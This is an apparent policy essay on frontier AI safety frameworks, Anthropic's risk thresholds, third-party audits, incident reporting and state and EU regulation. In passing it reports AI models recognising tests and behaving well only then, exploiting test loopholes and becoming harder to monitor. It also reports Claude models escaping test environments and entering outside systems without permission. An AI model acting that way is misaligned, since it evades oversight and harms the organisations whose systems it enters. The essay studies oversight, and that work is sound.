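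The research threshold is one example. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined this part of the report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

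On 2 November Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, according to *Anthropic* (2026) by the news digest Ghosts in the Machine. A week later, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

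*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. But the distinction matters because the policy's strictest conditions apply only to a model that crosses the threshold. Even then, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations. In the first, it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs.

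### Were the thresholds fixed in advance?

The result of a check against a capability threshold, like that of the Deepwater Horizon crew's pressure test, is harder to explain away if someone has decided in advance what counts as a failure. However, Anthropic reworded its research threshold in February, April and July 2026. The July change took effect a week before the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models.

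Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half of last year's speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at last year's speed. The tools would have doubled the pace relative to progress without them, but under the July wording this doesn't count, because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is no particular sign of one. That reason is sensible, but the July wording also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold just as the models were getting close to it.

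The best argument against a cynical reading is that Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, under the July wording. It may have done so partly because of secondary risk, since shareholders can sue a company that hides a danger from them. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

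### AI safety cases and models that recognise tests

A Risk Report is similar to a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that developers typically use in a safety case: the model can't do the dangerous thing, safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers have to rely more on the other two.

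Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It considers each of these enough on its own to call the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

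Combining the four pieces of evidence adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of misalignment at 50%, and each piece of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1.2%. If all four rest on the same mistaken assumption, they are worth no more than one of them, and the chance is still 25%.

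Tests could share a mistake if models recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in the tests. A dangerous model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get the same results as a safe one, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. It also had Claude review the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is a poor check on whether Claude is misleading anyone.

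Developers can design some tests to err on the side of caution. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured its GPT-6 Astra model's abilities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, and wants regulators to make developers disclose when they have made such choices.

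### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a non-profit, assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table also shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

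| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical developer could therefore triple its score without developing any new practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments by using phrases like "may consider", even about pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

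These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. It is unclear whether a higher score means less danger. For example, companies gain points for having an executive risk officer, but the evidence from banks on chief risk officers is mixed. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

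METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody has yet shown how much the frameworks reduce harm. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls risk management for AI "still immature" and mentions significant gaps in the evidence. There are too few developers for counts of disasters to fill those gaps.

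### Which commitments became firmer or looser

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The table shows the main changes since 2025.

| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
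|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger at this level is misuse by many users |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models | Looser | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Firmer | Public goals push staff to do difficult work |
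| July 2026 | Research threshold excludes a steady overall pace | Narrower | The threshold should catch runaway acceleration |
| July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | Looser | Some evidence is too sensitive to share widely |

In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested an outside review for the August report.

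The argument that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on how other developers would react. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two careless ones add 3 points each. If the careful one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 7 to 6. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it adds more than 1 point to the risk from the others, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to copy. That may be true, but it is hard to measure, and any developer can make the same argument about the others.

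GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company won't fulfil. It also raises the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. A promise that nobody intends to keep would be a clear case of policy-practice decoupling, which is a reason to remove it, but the public also loses a standard to hold the company to.

OpenAI had already said, in the April 2025 revision of its framework, that it might adjust some of its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks, preferring to deal with it through other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. It also extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale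 uses of models inside the company, because these can be dangerous even if the public never gets access.

### Has a framework changed a release?

The frameworks' clearest effect has been on safeguards. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched these filters on in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The new filters changed the product itself, though some companies might have added safeguards anyway for fear of bad publicity.

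The filters also had a gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a problem with its classifiers (the models that do the filtering) had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As at Geismar, the safeguard was on record but not fully in place.

Delays are rarer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay came less than three weeks after the company declared that its research threshold had been met. But its policy doesn't appear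 to have required a delay, so the framework may only partly explain the decision.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a display of caution to win approval. But Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, which is a large commitment if the caution was only for show. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

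By contrast, according to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. The company said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability.

### When developers publish bad news

Developers publish some evidence against themselves, which they would avoid collecting if their frameworks existed only for appearances. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In the August Risk Report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

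Disclosing the eleven-month gap in the filters is stronger evidence of candour, because outsiders were unlikely to find the gap. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor was also unwelcome news about a product it was releasing.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It shared unpublished information with METR for a review, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support that claim.

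But Anthropic controlled much of what outsiders could see and publish. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. According to Martino Lena, the company did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to the model before releasing it.

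Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, which would help because readers might never learn of a vetoed review.

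## What regulators of AI developers can require and check

No law prevented Anthropic from vetoing METR's review of its Risk Report. Several governments have now written rules for frontier developers, but most of these rules let a developer choose its own outside evaluator, and some don't require one.

### The rules in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that California trusts the companies to design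 their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies verify their claims.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same frameworks and reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will pay the office's costs.

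Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law uses the same template but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. No other state requires such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases but lets developers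 choose them.

The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

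In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, and to aim for a board committee meeting by that date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Regime | Who picks the auditor or evaluator | Access | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
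|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, if it uses one | Up to the developer | Framework, and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | Up to the developer | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer | Everything the auditor reasonably needs | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
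| European Union | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Nothing required | None |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors a fairly narrow job. They will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which largely means following a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose two developers find that their new models give useful help with biological weapons, and both release them anyway. The auditor must report the developer that had promised never to release such a model, but could pass the one that had promised to "consider" more safeguards and did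 so, although the danger is the same.

New York can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues had already found that most frameworks avoid firm commitments. But the state laws make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

### When planning rules work

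The state and European laws are mostly management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend where firms differ and harm is hard to measure. Regulators can supervise a firm less if its interests match the public's. If they don't match, regulators must be able to judge whether the firm's risk management plan is good and check whether the firm follows it.

Harm is hard to measure in AI too, because regulators can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. Frontier developers probably differ less than chemical plants do, but their methods change so fast that a rule prescribing particular safeguards could soon be out of date. So the case for rules that require developers to plan is reasonably good.

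Developers' interests only partly match the public's. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $5 billion on average. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it at most $0.5 billion on average, and it does better without it. It is also doubtful that regulators can recognise a good plan. Even METR, with unpublished data, couldn't settle whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the research threshold.

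Management-based regulation can also fail in a firm whose directors support it. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied Australian mining companies that had well-developed safety systems and committed senior managers. Results still varied from mine to mine. Where workers and site managers distrusted the people above them, they completed the paperwork without changing how they worked. A regulator who read the company's plans or met its directors would not have seen this.

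A frontier developer employs highly paid engineers in a few offices, but it depends just as much on staff reporting problems. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One newspaper report can't show how common this is, but if staff learn that warnings achieve nothing, they will soon stop using the framework's reporting procedure.

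### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of AI systems, on a much smaller problem. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software passes applicants from different groups. If it passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by posting its results even if the ratio is very low.

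For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers that posted no audit had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its software does, so an outsider can't distinguish an employer that ignored the law from one that had no such software. An employer with a bad ratio had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply, since posting the ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

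The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants rarely know how software has scored them. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office reported that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had also looked at 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

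The state laws on frontier AI leave less room for dispute about who is covered. They define their scope by computing power and revenue, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it is exempt. The comptroller's finding is more worrying for these laws, because the agency did look for violations and still missed most of the potential ones, even though they were far simpler to check than whether a model could help to build a weapon. Neither review measured whether the audits reduced discrimination.

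### Choosing and paying the auditor

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest after researchers took away the factories' power to choose and pay them. None of the five regimes routinely assigns auditors. The Illinois act forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids pay that depends on the audit's results. Those rules are worth having, but the Gujarat factories could get false reports without a contract that tied pay to results, and a developer in Illinois can still hire a different auditor the next year.

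Auditors probably have a stronger incentive to approve bad reports in AI than in company accounting, because there are so few clients. Suppose an audit firm works only for the six companies in the White House accord, and each provides a sixth of its income. Even if a scandal would destroy the firm, approving a bad report to keep a client pays whenever the chance of discovery is below about 17%. For an accounting firm with 100 clients, the threshold is 1%.

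Some auditors also want stricter rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. But the worry about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where plants paid far less than an honest audit cost.

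The usual objection to assigning auditors is that very few people can do the work. A lottery also ignores differences in expertise, and a team that understands biological weapons may know little about AI agents. A regulator could instead keep a separate list of auditors for each type of risk and assign a team from it for a fixed term of several years. California has the beginnings of such a list. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state passed laws in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors, create a state registry and ban anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors.

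Pooling the fees would be easier. New York will already charge developers a share of its new office's costs, and a similar charge could pay for auditors. If each audit cost $10 million, that would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.02% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Developers would still choose their own auditors unless the state took over that decision.

Until then, much depends on what developers count as independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. The company has begun giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would also rule out evaluators that have other significant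 business with the developer. That might exclude Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

### Repeating tests without notice

A developer that doesn't want to find a dangerous ability can test for it half-heartedly. Someone could discover this by repeating a few of the developer's tests, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

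In one respect this should work even better for AI, because a regulator can repeat a test on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 40% of 200 tasks needed for a cyberattack. If an equally competent team repeated the test, the two results would usually differ by no more than about 10 percentage points by chance. A result of 60% would be good evidence that the developer's test was weak or its report was wrong. The regulator could get much of the benefit by repeating only a few tests, as long as the developer didn't know in advance which ones.

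Repeating tests works less well for checking a model's intentions than its abilities, because a model that recognises tests can give both teams misleading results. The repeat team also has to be good at drawing out a model's abilities, or it will confirm a result that is too low. Long laboratory trials would be too slow to repeat, so a regulator would probably have to limit repeats to tests that run on a computer in a few days.

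### Seeing what the company doesn't publish

An auditor who reads only published documents can't tell whether the company left out a bad result. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report probably depended on access to unpublished data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can prove. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. No current audit goes beyond level 1. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. At level 4, they could rule out any deception by the company that would change their conclusions.

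They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so for now even a careful auditor has to assume some honesty from the company, unlike someone back-checking a chimney.

Developers object that auditors could leak secrets that would help competitors or people planning an attack, which is a fair concern about model weights and weapons tests. The Illinois act therefore lets developers forbid auditors from taking notes or copies and require them to read material on the company's premises. An auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding that the company disputes. The act also lets the developer redact the report before publishing it, and gives state officials a right only to the redacted version. The developer must explain its redactions as far as it safely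 can, but officials would have to judge the explanation without seeing the removed text.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. This seems a better compromise than the Illinois one, provided the auditor controls what the summary concludes. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control.

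A yearly audit may also be too slow. If a developer releases a new model every two months, the audit will cover six models, most of which will have been on sale for months. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Matters that change more slowly, such as who in the company can stop a release, could wait for the yearly audit.

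### Reporting incidents

Incident reports let a regulator learn from failures that no auditor predicted. The New York and Illinois acts give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's gives them 15 days. All three require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, an incident generally has to involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase the risk of a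 catastrophe. A break-in would probably not count if nobody was injured and the model did not deceive anyone at the company.

That is a serious gap, because near misses are the main evidence available about disasters that haven't happened. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In October the White House's AI task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but no law allows it to punish companies that don't.

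A wider definition would bring more reports, and someone would have to sort the important from the trivial, as the British analysts did with accountants' suspicions of money laundering. Developers may also avoid looking for incidents that they would have to report. Penalties can counter this, as OSHA's fines for poor injury records apparently did. But while an injured worker knows about the injury, a break-in by a model may be recorded only in the developer's logs, so an auditor would need to search those logs for incidents that the company missed or chose not to report.

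The public will learn little from the reports. New York and Illinois exempt them from freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. Researchers outside government will struggle to tell from these summaries which safeguards failed.

### Penalties for false statements

California, New York and Illinois forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should deter a company from inventing a test result, but it won't stop one from choosing the most optimistic of several defensible estimates, as a bank can with its risk models. The New York and Illinois laws exempt statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

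The states' fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, which could be $1.5 billion for the same company, and it can also fine developers for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue under it. Shareholder lawsuits may be a bigger threat to a listed company than enforcement by either state.

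Heavy penalties for false statements could make developers less candid, because a company that says less is less likely to say something false. Some of the most useful disclosures, such as Anthropic's about the eleven-month gap in its filters, might shrink to the legal minimum. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger. So does requiring developers to disclose certain facts, because they then can't avoid liability by keeping quiet. The penalties also work only if somebody notices that a statement is false.

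### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does, and they can recognise a misleading report that looks fine to outsiders. California bars large developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes stronger internal reporting duties in Illinois. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

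The evidence from workplaces is encouraging but indirect. After OSHA publicised violations, tips from workers rose, mostly in states with strong unions. Workers seem to speak up more when they think someone will act and when they have some protection. No study has measured whether protecting AI staff prevents harm.

Illinois defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while working on a different product might not be covered. Companies worry that a wider definition would encourage staff to leak trade secrets. A regulator could reduce that risk by accepting reports confidentially, if it employs people who can understand them.

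### Testers on the government's payroll

If a regulator has no testers of its own, it depends on what developers and their chosen auditors tell it. The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office under New York's act mainly receives incident reports and disclosure statements and publishes summaries. The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled testers, but it depends on developers' cooperation, which it didn't get before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.

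American meat inspectors kept the right to take their own samples after plants began writing safety plans, and it would be sensible to copy this by having AI models tested independently of their developers. But extra pollution inspections in Gujarat achieved little, partly because few led to serious penalties. Independent testers would therefore need the backing of a regulator that can delay or restrict a release. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act, although it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

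Hiring is the main difficulty. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but an official who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Because the field is small, a long waiting period could leave both short of staff.

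### Auditing rules or promises

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American company accounts. The government would approve its standards, and the body could strike off auditors who did poor work. This would address the problem that Desai raises. But a government can also weaken such a body, as the PCAOB's recent budget cuts show. Several of the people who proposed it work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as relevant experience.

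Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about what the law should demand now. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A weakness of this plan is that the evidence will come largely from the companies, so its quality will depend on how well the state can check it.

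Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they are quicker than laws. Companies agreed to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. Companies can also change a commitment when the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. If that is true, there is also reason to doubt that anyone would notice if a company broke a commitment.

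Industry promises in other sectors have a mixed record at best. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but showed no benefit for pollution. Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, which suggests that the accord would work better if a law backed it than if it replaced one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company sued over a disaster could cite its auditor's report in its defence, much as employers once cited their grievance procedures in court.

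The accord is too new for anyone to know whether it has made models safer, but people can judge the auditors' contracts much sooner. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) already questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will produce meaningful oversight. The accord doesn't require the six companies to publish whom they hired, what the auditors may see, who can edit the reports or on what grounds a company can dismiss its auditors. If they publish these details, readers can compare them before the first audit is finished.
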